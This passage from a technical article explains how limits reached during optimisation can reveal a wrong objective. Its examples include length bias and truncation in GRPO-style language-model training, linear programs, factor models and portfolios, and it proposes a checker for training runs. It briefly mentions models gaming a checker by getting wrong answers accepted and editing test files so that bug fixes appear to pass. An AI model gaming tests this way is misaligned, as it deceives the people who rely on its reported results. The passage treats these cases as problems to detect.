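Limiting that ability can help, as it does when training stops at the edge of the triangle. Marklund and colleagues show that, under a mild condition, even an objective with very little information can improve on the uninformed policy if the optimiser isn't allowed to move too far from that policy. They prove that a suitable objective and degree of restraint exist, but the proof doesn't give a way to find them. They also suggest updating the objective as the system learns, much as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do.

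Later in the year, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) changed the definition of catastrophe. The upper reference point became the value of the world if nobody deploys the AI. The lower one, the *orthogonal value*, is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences. In the computer game Minecraft, for example, this might mean replacing a city with randomly chosen blocks. The degree of catastrophe is how far performance falls from the upper point towards the lower one.

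The recommender's failure is mild on this scale. Suppose that total utility stays at 16 without the optimiser and that the orthogonal value is 4. The proxy's optimum of 14.1 is worse than doing nothing, but the drop from 16 to 14.1 is less than a sixth of the drop from 16 to 4.

The theory also assumes that the optimiser keeps maximising the proxy while it acts. But developers often train an AI with reinforcement learning, stop training early and then deploy it with its parameters frozen. In their first paper, Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when such a system is safe to future work.

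## Language-model training: answers that grow to the length limit

A language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time and stops when it produces a special end token. Developers set a maximum number of tokens during training because long answers take time and computing power, and the program cuts off any answer that reaches the maximum. The *truncation rate* is the share of answers cut off this way, similar to the saturation rate for a robot's motors.

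In a typical reinforcement-learning run on maths questions, the model writes several answers to each question. A checking program gives each answer a reward of 1 if its result is correct and 0 otherwise. Training then makes the tokens in the better answers more likely and those in the worse answers less likely. An answer cut off at the length limit usually contains no result, so it earns 0.

The reward doesn't depend on length, yet answers often get longer during training, sometimes until many of them reach the length limit. Longer reasoning may solve harder problems, in which case the search space is too small and developers should raise the limit. But the training objective may also favour length by accident, and then a higher limit would only produce longer answers.

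### How often answers reach the limit

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), runs in which 10 to 15 per cent of answers hit the length limit typically became unstable, and their performance didn't recover unless someone intervened. With the most stable training recipe, the share of answers that hit the limit stayed below 5 per cent for over 90 per cent of the run. For a larger model, that share stayed below 2 per cent.

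That recipe also interrupts the model after 10,000 to 12,000 tokens of reasoning by inserting a sentence that says time is up and the model should give its answer. This probably keeps the truncation rate low even when the model would have kept reasoning, so a low rate is weaker evidence that such a run is healthy.

In some runs, the truncation rate starts high and falls during training. In *GlyphBench* (2026), it fell from 22.6 to 6.5 per cent at a limit of about 32,000 tokens. The average answer shrank from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700, while accuracy rose. *PAEC* (2026) reports that about a tenth of answers hit a much lower limit of 3,072 tokens at the start, and fewer did later. In one run in *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), the rate fell only from 23.3 to 18.6 per cent, yet accuracy rose from 43.9 to 68.2 per cent. Khatri and colleagues' danger level of 10 to 15 per cent therefore doesn't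 apply to every run, and a rising rate is more worrying than a high one.

### When longer reasoning helps

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during reinforcement learning, which many people took as a sign that the model was learning to check and correct its own work. Longer answers can be better, up to a point. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) trained three small models with length penalties of various strengths. In most comparisons, accuracy rose with average length, then levelled off or fell.

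One model solved 24.7 per cent of the problems in AIME 2024, an American maths competition, with answers of about 6,600 tokens. Without a length penalty, it used over 12,000 tokens and solved 19.5 per cent. On the harder 2025 competition, its accuracy rose with answer length over the whole range, from 13.3 to 21.5 per cent.

Nohara and colleagues also looked at the result each model gave most often when it answered the same question many times. As answers got longer, this most common result was right for more questions, but individual answers differed from it more often. Longer reasoning therefore improved the most common result even where overall accuracy had stopped rising.

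### How dividing by length favours long wrong answers

DeepSeek's training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), supports the second explanation. For a group of $G$ answers to one question, it maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\rho_{i,t}, \qquad A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)},$$

leaving out a rule that limits the size of each update. Here $n_i$ is the number of tokens in answer $i$ and $R_i$ is its reward. The *advantage* $A_i$ is positive for answers that are better than the group's average and negative for worse ones. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares a token's probability now with its probability when the model wrote the answer, so it starts at 1.

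Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that the factor $1/n_i$ gives every answer the same total weight, so each token in a long answer counts for less. Suppose the model writes two right answers of 300 tokens each and two wrong answers, one of 100 tokens and one of 1,000. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are 1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones. The table leaves out the factor $1/G$, which is the same for every answer.

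| Answer | Advantage | Weight per token, divided by own length | Weight per token, divided by 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 300 tokens (two answers) | 1 | 0.0033 | 0.001 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 | −0.001 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 | −0.001 |

GRPO divides by answer length, so if one wrong answer is ten times as long as another, training discourages each of its tokens only a tenth as strongly. This favors longer answers when the model is wrong. Among right answers, training encourages each token of a shorter one more strongly. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) adds that hard training questions should lengthen answers, because the model gets more of them wrong.

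*Cliff* (2026) estimates the overall effect by adding up the weights on all the tokens that continue an answer and subtracting the weights on the end tokens. If every token has equal weight, the total is positive only when right answers are longer than wrong ones on average. In the example, right answers average 300 tokens and wrong ones 550, so the total is −0.5, a push towards shorter answers. With GRPO's division, the total is about +0.009, a very slight push towards longer ones. The measure is crude because it treats every token as a point where the model might have stopped.

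The reward in this example is correct, but the formula that turns rewards into updates is wrong, so the program optimises something other than the expected reward.

### The correction and its effect

Liu and colleagues derived the update from the expected reward and found that it should not divide by length or by the standard deviation. Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO, removes both divisions. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong.

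In a comparison on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, answers got longer with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO while the reward was rising. They kept getting longer with GRPO after the reward's growth had slowed, but levelled off with Dr. GRPO. Wrong answers on test questions were also much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about the same. Dr. GRPO removes two terms from GRPO, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length.

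Liu and colleagues found the same division in five popular open-source programs for PPO, an older training method, although PPO's published formula doesn't contain it. They suspect programmers carried it over from an earlier stage of training, where every text has the same length and the division is harmless.

Later studies suggest that the size of the bias depends on the model and the method. Nohara and colleagues found that wrong answers were much longer than right ones when they trained one base model with GRPO's averaging. A second model, which had already learned to reason at length from another model, trained without trouble. Its answers to the same question varied much less in length, so dividing by length distorted training less. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the effects on right and wrong answers mostly cancel out in GRPO, but that the bias is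 considerably stronger in GSPO, a related method.

Dividing by length also can't explain all of the growth. If every answer to a question is right, all the advantages are zero and GRPO learns nothing from that question. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that answers to such questions still got longer. It attributes this to training on hard questions, where the model learns to use words that start another round of reasoning and then uses them on easy questions too.

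### Length bias in learned rewards

An earlier form of length bias came from the reward. To train chatbots, developers often use a *reward model*, a second model that learns to predict which of two answers people prefer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied three such models. On general questions, training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared answers of similar length, only 2 per cent of the improvement in reward remained.

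They then replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length. AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56 per cent of the time, almost as often as with the real reward model (58 per cent). The judges may have favoured long answers too.

On technical questions, 53 per cent of the improvement remained after the same comparison. Singhal and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the answers were already close to the length limit, so making them longer couldn't raise the reward much. If so, the tight limit hid part of the reward model's bias, just as a tight limit on output hid the workshop's missing cost.

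Scoring maths answers with a checking program avoids this bias, but newer rewards can bring it back. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) describes a reward that can be computed without knowing the correct answer. The reward averages a quantity over the answer's tokens, which made it depend on length. Without a correction, answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. In *Cliff*, a wrong answer can earn credit for the reasoning before its first mistake. With full credit, answers averaged 1,959 tokens and accuracy was 64.0 per cent, compared with 1,506 tokens and 65.7 per cent with no credit.

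Answers can also shrink to almost nothing, as they did under ordinary GRPO in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026). Under the paper's own reward, answers grew without limit unless the reward included a length penalty.

### What to do with answers that the program cuts off

Giving a truncated answer the same reward as a wrong one can punish sound reasoning for being unfinished. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a training system from the company ByteDance and university researchers, tried two alternatives. One, *overlong filtering*, leaves truncated answers out of the training update. Adding it to ordinary GRPO raised the score on AIME 2024 from 30 to 36 per cent.

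The second alternative, *soft overlong punishment*, subtracts a penalty from the reward. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens and rises steadily to 1 at the maximum of 20,480, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5. It raised the score from 38 to 41 per cent in a system that by then included another change. *DAPO* also replaced GRPO's averaging with equal weight for every token in a group. That change added only one point, but Yu and colleagues found that training became more stable and answer length grew in a healthier way.

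Whether filtering out truncated answers helps depends on the limit. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) trained a model in stages with increasing limits. Filtering helped at 8,000 tokens, made almost no difference at 24,000 and hurt at 32,000. A low limit cuts off many good answers, and punishing those adds a lot of noise. At a high limit, presumably, more of the truncated answers are rambling ones that deserve the penalty. In *VL Norm* (2025), filtering produced the longest answers of the methods compared and didn't improve performance.

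Filtering can even create a new specification error, as Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, showed. PPO trains a second network, the *critic*, to predict the reward, and updates the model according to how far each answer beats the prediction. If developers filter truncated answers out of both networks' training, the critic learns the average reward of *finished* answers. Zhou and colleagues proved that, with a perfectly accurate critic and each answer treated as a single action, the objective becomes

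$$E[R \mid \text{finished}] \quad\text{instead of}\quad E[R].$$

Suppose one model finishes 90 per cent of its answers and gets half of those right, so 45 per cent of all its answers are right. A second model finishes only 10 per cent and gets 80 per cent of those right, so 8 per cent of all its answers are right. The filtered objective ranks the second model higher because it counts only finished answers.

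Zhou and colleagues saw a similar result when they trained a model on 200 programming problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The reward on finished answers rose while the truncation rate approached 100 per cent, and the overall reward stayed low. Anyone tracking only the reward on finished answers would have missed the mistake, which was visible in the truncation rate. Training the critic on all answers while filtering only the model's own updates worked better, though a later spike in truncation still interrupted the run.

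Developers can also use truncation on purpose. *DLER* (2025) treats it as the simplest possible length penalty and sets a limit that cuts off long answers to teach the model to be brief. A high truncation rate early in such a run is intended, but it makes rewards more variable, and accuracy fell under GRPO until the researchers changed how they normalised the rewards.

### Divergence from the starting model

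Some training runs also limit how far the model may move from its starting point. The usual measure is the *KL divergence*, which is zero if two models give every token the same probability and grows as they differ more. A strong optimiser normally reaches a cap on this divergence, whether or not the reward is correct.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 20 per cent of the time. Answering it correctly every time requires a divergence of at least 1.61, so any lower cap binds. With a cap of 0.5, the model can reach at most about 66 per cent. Raising the cap to 0.6 would add roughly 5 points, consistent with a multiplier of about 0.49. A run with a sound reward can therefore stay at the cap while a separate measure of quality, such as human ratings, keeps improving. If only the reward improves, the optimiser may be using the permitted divergence to exploit a flaw in the reward.

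Many runs use a penalty on divergence instead of a cap, so there is no fixed limit to reach. In Singhal and colleagues' experiment on general questions, tripling the penalty cut the average answer from 230 to 120 tokens. But length still accounted for about 85 per cent of the improvement in reward, so the larger penalty reduced the effect of the bias without removing it.

For maths training, Liu and colleagues and *DAPO* both dropped the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A reward model becomes unreliable when answers differ too much from the ones it learned from, but a program that checks the final result doesn't have this problem. A model that is learning to reason may also need to move a long way from where it started.

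### A perfect reward and an entropy of zero

If the reward for a correct answer is 1, the average reward can't exceed 1, and reaching that maximum is normal on easy questions. *DAPO* found that the share of questions with only correct answers kept growing during training, and replaced those questions because the model no longer learned anything from them. On a varied set of difficult questions, a healthy run usually levels off below 1. Khatri and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 0.61 for their standard run and 0.71 for a larger model, on questions kept out of training.

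A sudden perfect score on difficult questions is suspicious, as Feldt's aircraft-brake results were. The model may have memorised the answers, or it may be giving wrong answers that the checking program accepts. The reward on the training questions can't rule out either explanation, and in *DAPO* it was often only weakly correlated with accuracy on other questions. Testing the model on new questions would expose memorisation, but someone also has to read its answers in case the checker is still accepting wrong ones.

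*Entropy* measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are, and it is zero if the model always makes the same choice. Such a model is a corner policy and can be optimal for a correct reward, so zero entropy doesn't show that the objective is wrong. But reaching zero entropy too early in training can stop the model from improving, because if every attempt at a difficult question is almost identical and wrong, there is no better attempt to learn from.

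*DAPO* traced the early collapse in entropy partly to the rule that limits how much each update can change a token's probability. With the usual limit of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 1 per cent can rise only to 1.2 per cent, while one at 90 per cent can rise to 100. Raising the upper limit to 28 per cent kept entropy higher and improved the AIME score from 36 to 38 per cent.

It is less clear what healthy entropy looks like. *DAPO* got its best results when entropy rose slowly, but entropy fell in all of Khatri and colleagues' runs. Two of those runs, with different batch sizes, had almost the same entropy at each step, yet the one with larger batches performed much better. Entropy can therefore fall in a successful run. The fall becomes a concern when entropy is near zero, accuracy is still low and repeated attempts hardly differ.

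### Separating useful length from accidental length

The easiest check is to compare the lengths of right and wrong answers to the same questions before and after training. Growth mainly in wrong answers suggests that the objective is at fault. In *R²PO* (2026), after 100 steps of GRPO, right answers still averaged 212 tokens, while wrong ones had grown from 281 to 295. The difference is small and comes from only 100 test questions, but it is in the direction expected from the length bias.

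Wrong answers were already longer than correct ones before training, so comparing lengths only after training would be misleading. *Frustratingly Easy Majority Voting Using Length Conditioning* (2026) says that researchers still disagree about why wrong answers are longer, and that the pattern also appears, less strongly, in a model trained without GRPO. Truncated answers add to the difference because they are the longest and usually count as wrong, so it helps to report them separately.

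Raising the limit is a more direct test, and developers can first try it on a finished model without retraining it. If most of the truncated answers then reach a correct result, the old limit was too low. When Nohara and colleagues raised the limit from about 32,000 to 64,000 tokens for one model, the truncation rate hardly changed, so a lack of space wasn't the main problem.

Khatri and colleagues raised the length limit in training from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, and the estimated ceiling on performance rose from 0.61 to 0.645, more than their margin of error of 0.02. But progress was slower at first, and the run took about 11,300 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) to make half of its eventual improvement, compared with 2,500 at the lower limit. Someone who stopped the comparison early would have seen no benefit from the higher limit.

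The last check is to remove the suspect term and train again with everything else unchanged. If answers stop growing and accuracy holds, the extra length was a side effect of that term. When Khatri and colleagues put GRPO's averaging back into their recipe, the performance ceiling changed by no more than the margin of error, which suggests that the division by length contributes little to accuracy. Their recipe interrupts long reasoning, though, so the result is weak evidence about how much the division would lengthen answers on its own.

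## How to tell an informative boundary from an expected one

A language model's answers can reach the length limit because the questions are hard or because the training formula favours long answers. Most of the other cases are similarly ambiguous. The table gives one example of each.

| Case | Limit reached | Would a correct problem reach it? | What was wrong | What revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
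| Linear program (Dantzig's diet) | A corner, with 500 gallons of vinegar | Yes, some corner | Vinegar counted as solid food | The menu |
| Hyperparameter search | Top of the learning-rate range | Not if the range is wide enough | The range was too narrow | Widening the range |
| Engineering design (beam) | Smallest radius in the range | No, the strength limit comes first | Missing strength requirement | Monotonicity analysis |
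| Factor analysis | Error variance at or below zero | Sometimes, in small samples | Often nothing, sometimes a missing factor | Testing whether the variance is really negative |
| Robot controller | Full motor power | Yes, if power costs little | Nothing, unless the designer also cares about wear | Running it on a real machine |
| Omitted attributes (recommender) | Well-being at zero | Only if people value it little | Well-being missing from the objective | Asking what people value |
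| Language-model training | Maximum answer length | Sometimes, on hard questions | Training formula divided by length | Comparing right and wrong answers |

The limit itself was most of the evidence only for the learning rate and the beam, because a correct version of either problem would have stopped earlier. In the other five cases, the useful evidence came from somewhere else. Five questions help to separate an informative boundary from an expected one:

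1. Does the structure of the problem predict a boundary?
2. Is the limit a real limit or a search limit?
3. How large is the multiplier, in units that mean something?
4. Does the answer follow the limit when someone widens it?
5. Does independent evidence put the right answer in the interior?

It's best to use the problem's structure to predict where the optimum will lie before running the optimiser, so that the result can't influence the prediction. A linear objective leads to a corner, and an objective that keeps improving with some variable leads to a limit on that variable. In those problems, the useful prediction is which limits will bind. In Wilde's hydraulic cylinder problem, for example, only one combination of limits can bind at the optimum, so any other would point to an error.

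The optimiser's output can't show whether a bound is real, so the modeller has to record where each bound came from. A note beside it such as "supplier's maximum" or "guess" is enough.

A multiplier is useful when someone can compare it with a price they know. A farmer who reads that a bushel of corn is worth almost ten times its market price will suspect the model. A small multiplier offers little reassurance, because in the recommender example well-being was at its worst possible value and its multiplier was still zero.

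If the optimum moves with a limit, the multipliers at two positions of the limit can show whether it will stop moving, and where. In the workshop with the correct objective, the multiplier is 6 at a limit of 2 units and 2 at a limit of 4. A straight line through those points reaches zero at 5, which is the interior optimum. This prediction is exact only because the cost is quadratic. When the cost is missing, the multiplier is 10 at both limits, so widening the range will never lead to an interior optimum.

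Independent evidence can come from observed behaviour or expert judgement, and it sometimes supports an extreme. One of Cook's readers noted that many chemical reactions work best under the most extreme conditions available, which is one reason chemists invented superacids. Cook replied that the model's extreme may match the physical one in such problems, but that biology and business are messier.

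### How far a boundary should shift belief

Suppose that 20 per cent of a team's optimisation problems contain an error. Of the faulty problems, 80 per cent end at a boundary, and of the correct ones, 10 per cent do. These numbers are only illustrative. Bayes' rule gives the probability of an error once the team sees a boundary optimum:

$$P(\text{error}\mid\text{boundary}) = \frac{0.8\times 0.2}{0.8\times 0.2 + 0.1\times 0.8} \approx 0.67.$$

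Out of 100 problems, 24 end at a boundary, and 16 of these, or two thirds, are faulty while 8 are correct. An interior optimum lowers the probability of an error to about 5 per cent, because only 4 of the 76 problems with interior optima are faulty.

An optimiser that solves linear programs at a corner returns a boundary optimum 100 per cent of the time, whether the objective is right or wrong. Finding the optimum at a corner therefore leaves the probability of an error at 20 per cent.

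The ratio of the two rates is what matters, and statistical simulations give some real values. The table uses the same invented starting probability, 20 per cent, for each problem.

| Problem | Boundary rate if faulty | Boundary rate if correct | Probability of an error after a boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative example | 80% | 10% | 67% |
| Linear program | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Simulated medical trials, curved effect of time treated as linear | 9–31% | At most 0.3% | At least 88% |
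| Simulated factor models that ignore some links | About 4% | About 4% | About 20% |

In the medical trials, a singular fit was strong evidence of a faulty model, even though most faulty models didn't produce one. The absence of one would lower the probability of a fault only slightly, to between 15 and 19 per cent. In the factor models from *What are the consequences of ignoring cross-loadings in bifactor models?*, a Heywood case was almost no evidence of a fault. The ratio can even fall below one, as in the simulations by Chen and colleagues, where models that left out more links had fewer Heywood cases. Seeing one there would make a badly incomplete model less likely.

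Sample size also changes the ratio, because chance produces fewer negative variances in larger samples, but a larger sample doesn't correct a wrong model. In *Structural equation modeling with factors and composites*, one method's rate fell from 46 per cent with samples of 20 to 0.6 per cent with samples of 60. If we treat those models as correct and keep the invented rate of 80 per cent for faulty ones, a negative variance raises the probability of an error to 30 per cent in the smaller samples and 97 per cent in the larger ones.

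Even at 97 per cent, the researcher wouldn't know what the error was. A missing factor can cause Heywood cases, but *Heywood you go away!* (Cooperman and Waller, 2021) also links these cases to models with too many factors. Adding a factor could therefore make the model worse.

Answers to the five questions can be used to update the probability further. Suppose that, among problems already at a boundary, the optimum moves to the new limit when the limit is widened in 90 per cent of faulty problems and 30 per cent of correct ones (also invented figures). If the optimum does move, the odds of an error triple, from 2:1 to 6:1, and the probability rises from 67 to 86 per cent. These rates have to describe problems at a boundary, not all problems, or the calculation counts some of the evidence twice.

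### Many variables

The more variables a problem has, the more likely it is that at least one of them ends at a limit by chance. Suppose that when the objective is correct, the best value of each variable is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, independently of the others. If we count the outer 5 per cent at each end of the range as the boundary, the chance that at least one of $n$ variables lands there is $1 - 0.9^n$. Suppose also that an error in the objective pushes one particular variable to a limit 80 per cent of the time and doesn't affect the rest.

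| Variables | At least one at a limit, correct problem | At least one at a limit, faulty problem | Probability of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 80% | 67% |
| 3 | 27% | 84% | 44% |
| 10 | 65% | 92% | 26% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 99.9% | 20% |

With 50 variables, finding that *some* variable is at a limit is no more informative than finding the optimum of a linear program at a corner. But if the modeller had named the suspicious variable in advance, finding that one at its limit would still raise the probability that the objective is wrong to 67 per cent.

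The same formula gives the share of a box's volume that lies near its edges. *BOCK* compares this volume's effect on a search to a physical force that pulls the search outwards. Trials can also land on the boundary because the model has very long length scales in some dimensions, as *Vanilla Bayesian Optimization Performs Great in High Dimensions* (2024) describes. The model then treats distant points as closely related to the best one so far, so a trial on the boundary may not be exploratory.

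The variables in real problems aren't independent, and in finance their dependence makes boundary optima even more common. An *efficient* portfolio has the lowest possible risk for its expected return. It often includes *short* positions, which are sales of borrowed shares and count as negative holdings. In *Impossible Frontiers*, Brennan and Lo (2008) drew patterns of risk at random around those that standard market models imply. The probability that every efficient portfolio had a short position was at least 91 per cent with 25 assets and 99.7 per cent with 100. An investor who can't sell short would then have at least one holding at the lower limit of zero.

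Portfolio managers had often blamed negative amounts on errors in estimating risks and returns. Brennan and Lo's result assumes perfect knowledge of both, so it doesn't depend on such errors, but it does depend on drawing the problems at random. In *Reply to "(Im)Possible Frontiers"*, Brennan and Lo (2015) report Levy and Roll's objection that efficient portfolios without short positions are rare but can be found everywhere, presumably as fractions are found everywhere on the number line although a random number is almost never a fraction. Optima may therefore fall on the boundary at a different rate in real problems than in random ones.

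### A correct portfolio that looks wrong

Kercheval and Sowunmi (2026), in *The Long-Only Minimum Variance Portfolio in a One-Factor Market*, worked out which assets an investor should hold to make risk as low as possible without selling short. In their model, each asset has a *beta*, $\beta_i$, which measures how strongly it moves with the market, and also moves on its own with variance $\delta_i^2$. The market's variance is $\sigma^2$. With the assets in order of increasing beta, the portfolio includes asset $i$ only if

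$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2} + \sum_{j<i} \frac{\beta_j(\beta_j - \beta_i)}{\delta_j^2} > 0.$$

Suppose the market's standard deviation is 15 per cent, that of each asset's own movements is 30 per cent, and equal numbers of assets have betas of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. With three of each, the best portfolio holds all nine assets. With five of each, it drops those with a beta of 1.5, and with 20 of each, it holds only the 20 with a beta of 0.5. As the number of assets grows, their own movements increasingly cancel out while the market's movements don't, so beta matters more.

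In Kercheval and Sowunmi's example with 5,000 assets, the best portfolio holds 319 of them. The other 4,681 are at zero, and most of the five questions wrongly suggest an error:

- The objective is a smooth curve with a single minimum, which gives no obvious reason to expect a boundary.
- The multipliers are positive, and removing all the limits would reduce the portfolio's standard deviation from about 2.5 to 1.1 per cent, by a rough calculation from the same figures.
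- Many amounts follow the limit when it moves. Without it, 1,696 assets would have short positions.
- Independent evidence seems to favour the interior, because investors as a whole own a positive amount of every asset.

Only the source of the limit on short selling suggests that the boundary is expected. Short selling is costly and complicated, so many investors can't or won't do it.

The problem is still correct, and the 319 assets are the right answer to it. Spreading money equally over all 5,000 would give a standard deviation of about 15 per cent, six times that of the 319-asset portfolio. A modeller who had worked out the condition on beta could have predicted the boundary, but knowing only that the objective was curved wasn't enough to answer the question about structure. The market evidence was about a different problem, because investors also want returns. Someone has to own the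 assets with high betas, even if an investor who cares only about risk should avoid them.

Each multiplier measures the effect of moving one limit while the rest stay fixed, so the multipliers can be misleading about what would happen if all the limits were removed. Here, loosening the limit on any one excluded asset would lead the investor to short it. But if the limits on all the excluded assets were removed at once, the investor would buy 2,985 of them, because short positions in the others would offset the market risk.

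### The same optimum in different variables

Whether an optimum touches a limit also depends on how the modeller writes the problem. Wang and De Boeck (2021), in *Heywood cases in unidimensional factor models and item response models*, compared three ways of analysing right and wrong answers to test questions. One version sets the total variance behind each answer to 1, so a loading of $\lambda$ leaves an error variance of $1 - \lambda^2$. Another sets the error variance to 1 instead, which turns the loading into

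$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}}.$$

A loading of 0.8 becomes 1.33, while 0.99 becomes 7 and 0.999 becomes 22. As $\lambda$ approaches 1, the new loading grows without limit, and for $\lambda$ above 1 it isn't a real number. The same fault therefore appears as a negative variance in the first version and as a failure to converge in the second. In item response theory, the third approach, it appears as an extremely large *discrimination*, the parameter for how sharply a question separates strong pupils from weak ones. A check for variances at zero would catch the fault in only one of the three approaches.

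Software can hide a boundary by storing a positive quantity as its logarithm. If the best variance is zero, its logarithm falls towards minus infinity until the program stops at a value such as −20. No variable has reached a limit, but a logarithm of −20 means a variance of about two billionths.

Rewriting a problem can also move its optimum from the interior to the boundary. To maximise any function $f(x)$, a modeller can add a variable $t$ and maximise $t$ subject to $t \le f(x)$. This leaves the best $x$ unchanged, but the new constraint always binds, with a multiplier of 1. Describing policies by visit counts, as Karwowski and colleagues do, has a similar effect because it puts a gentle policy at a corner. It is therefore safer to look for limits on quantities that mean something outside the model, such as kilograms, watts or words.

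### Wrong answers away from every limit

An error in the objective moves the optimum to a boundary only if nothing else in the objective limits the variable. Suppose, with invented figures, that a delivery company wants the cheapest speed $v$, in kilometres per hour, for driving through a town. For each kilometre, the driver's time costs $20/v$ dollars, fuel costs $0.00001v^2$ dollars and the risk of accidents costs $0.00007v^2$ dollars. The total is lowest at 50 kilometres per hour, where it is 60 cents per kilometre.

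If the modeller leaves out accidents, the optimum speed moves to 100. This is still an interior optimum in a search from 20 to 130, because fuel costs stop the speed from rising further. The modelled cost is 30 cents per kilometre, but the true cost is a dollar. Including accidents at a hundredth of their proper weight only lowers the optimum to 98.

An objective can be wrong even when no limit binds. There is then no multiplier to examine, and widening the range changes nothing. The recommender that put too much weight on revenue had this kind of fault, and none of its attributes was at its minimum. Independent evidence can still expose the error. For example, anyone who has driven through a town would reject 100 kilometres per hour.

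It also helps to list the costs and savings that balance at the optimum. At 100 kilometres per hour, driving 1 kilometre per hour faster would save about 0.2 cents of the driver's time per kilometre and use about 0.2 cents more fuel. A driver who saw this list would probably notice that it leaves out accidents.

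## Could the check be automated for AI training?

Someone has to know about driving to notice that a list of costs leaves out accidents, but comparing a quantity with its limit requires no such knowledge. A program can do it for thousands of quantities at once, as scikit-learn's warning does for a few. A checker for AI training would have to do more, because healthy runs also reach limits.

### How a checker could work

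Before the run, the designers list every quantity that has a limit, along with where the limit came from and how often they expect the run to reach it. The table shows part of such a list for an imaginary run that trains a language model to fix software bugs.

| Quantity | Limit | Source of the limit | Expected at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 16,000 tokens | Guess, to save computing time | Under 5% of answers |
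| Commands per task | 50 | Guess | Under 2% of tasks |
| Divergence from the starting model | 0.5 | Guess | Most of the run |
| Reward | 1 | Definition | Easy tasks only |
| Entropy | 0 | Definition | Never while accuracy is low |
| Test files changed | 0 | Definition | Always |

In the last row, the warning sign is a count that rises above its lower limit of zero, because a model that fixes bugs honestly has no reason to edit the tests.

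During the run, the program compares what happens with this list.

```
BEFORE THE RUN
for each quantity q and each of its limits L:
    record whether L is a real limit or a search limit
    record the expected share of time at L

AT EACH CHECK
for each q and L:
    share = fraction of recent values of q at or very near L
    if share is in the expected range: go to the next limit
    if L can move:
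        m = gain from loosening L by 1% of q's usual range
    if share is too high, L is a search limit
       and a short rerun is affordable:
        rerun with L moved outwards
        if q settles inside the new limit:
            keep the new limit and go to the next one
    flag (q, L, share, m, result of any rerun)
send the flags to a person
```

If every multiplier is measured as the gain from a 1 per cent change, they are all in units of reward and a person can compare them. For a motor's power limit, the program can often get the multiplier with little extra computation. Many training algorithms include a critic that predicts the future reward from each action, and the slope of that prediction at the limit is the multiplier. *The Local Optimality of Reinforcement Learning by Value Gradients* (2011) uses this slope to define saturation, counting an action as saturated only if it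 is at its limit and the slope there isn't zero.

The program should take the slope with respect to the action itself, because the tanh function that weakened the learning signal in Shamass's experiments would also make a strongly binding limit look harmless. If the slope points back into the range, the policy would do better with less power, so the optimiser hasn't reached the optimum.

Answer length has no such slope, so the program must either rerun training or let the finished model continue its truncated answers and count how many are correct.

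The recommender example showed that a multiplier of zero isn't a reason to drop a flag. The program also should never move a real limit by itself. If the limit is the current that a fuse can take, the rerun should be done in a simulator.

### What counts as normal

The last column is the hardest to fill in. *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports how often trained controllers for simulated robots gave commands above 95 per cent of the maximum. When a humanoid had to find its way through a simple maze, the share was 0.7 per cent with one training method and 92.3 per cent with another, so an expected range taken from one method would be useless for the other. Runs of a single method can also differ a lot. On one pushing task, the average share was 13.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 19.7 points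 across three runs.

Designers could measure the normal range in runs they trust. Suppose the program flags a quantity whenever it spends more time at its limit than in any of $n$ trusted runs. If the new run is also healthy, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the $n + 1$ runs, so the chance of a false alarm is $1/(n+1)$. With 20 trusted runs, that is almost 5 per cent for each quantity, and reducing it to 1 per cent takes 99. A team can do that many runs for a small model but not for its largest.

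*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends setting alarm levels before a run and acting when the run crosses one. According to the guide, most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. Two of its main warning signs are a fall towards zero in the entropy and in the spread of rewards among answers to the same question. Two others are sudden jumps in the divergence from the starting model and in the size of the updates, which needn't involve any limit.

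### Training with adjustable multipliers

Some training methods already calculate multipliers as they run. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the reply matched the wording of a human reply, and the other measured whether it had the same purpose, such as asking a question. In place of human judgement, they used the average of several other measures of text quality.

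When they trained on either reward alone, the separate score rose and then fell. They called the turning point the *proxy point*. They then gave the model a different problem, which was to stay as close as possible to its starting point while each reward $v_i$ equalled a threshold $\theta_i$ near its proxy point. The weight on each reward is a multiplier that changes during training, roughly as

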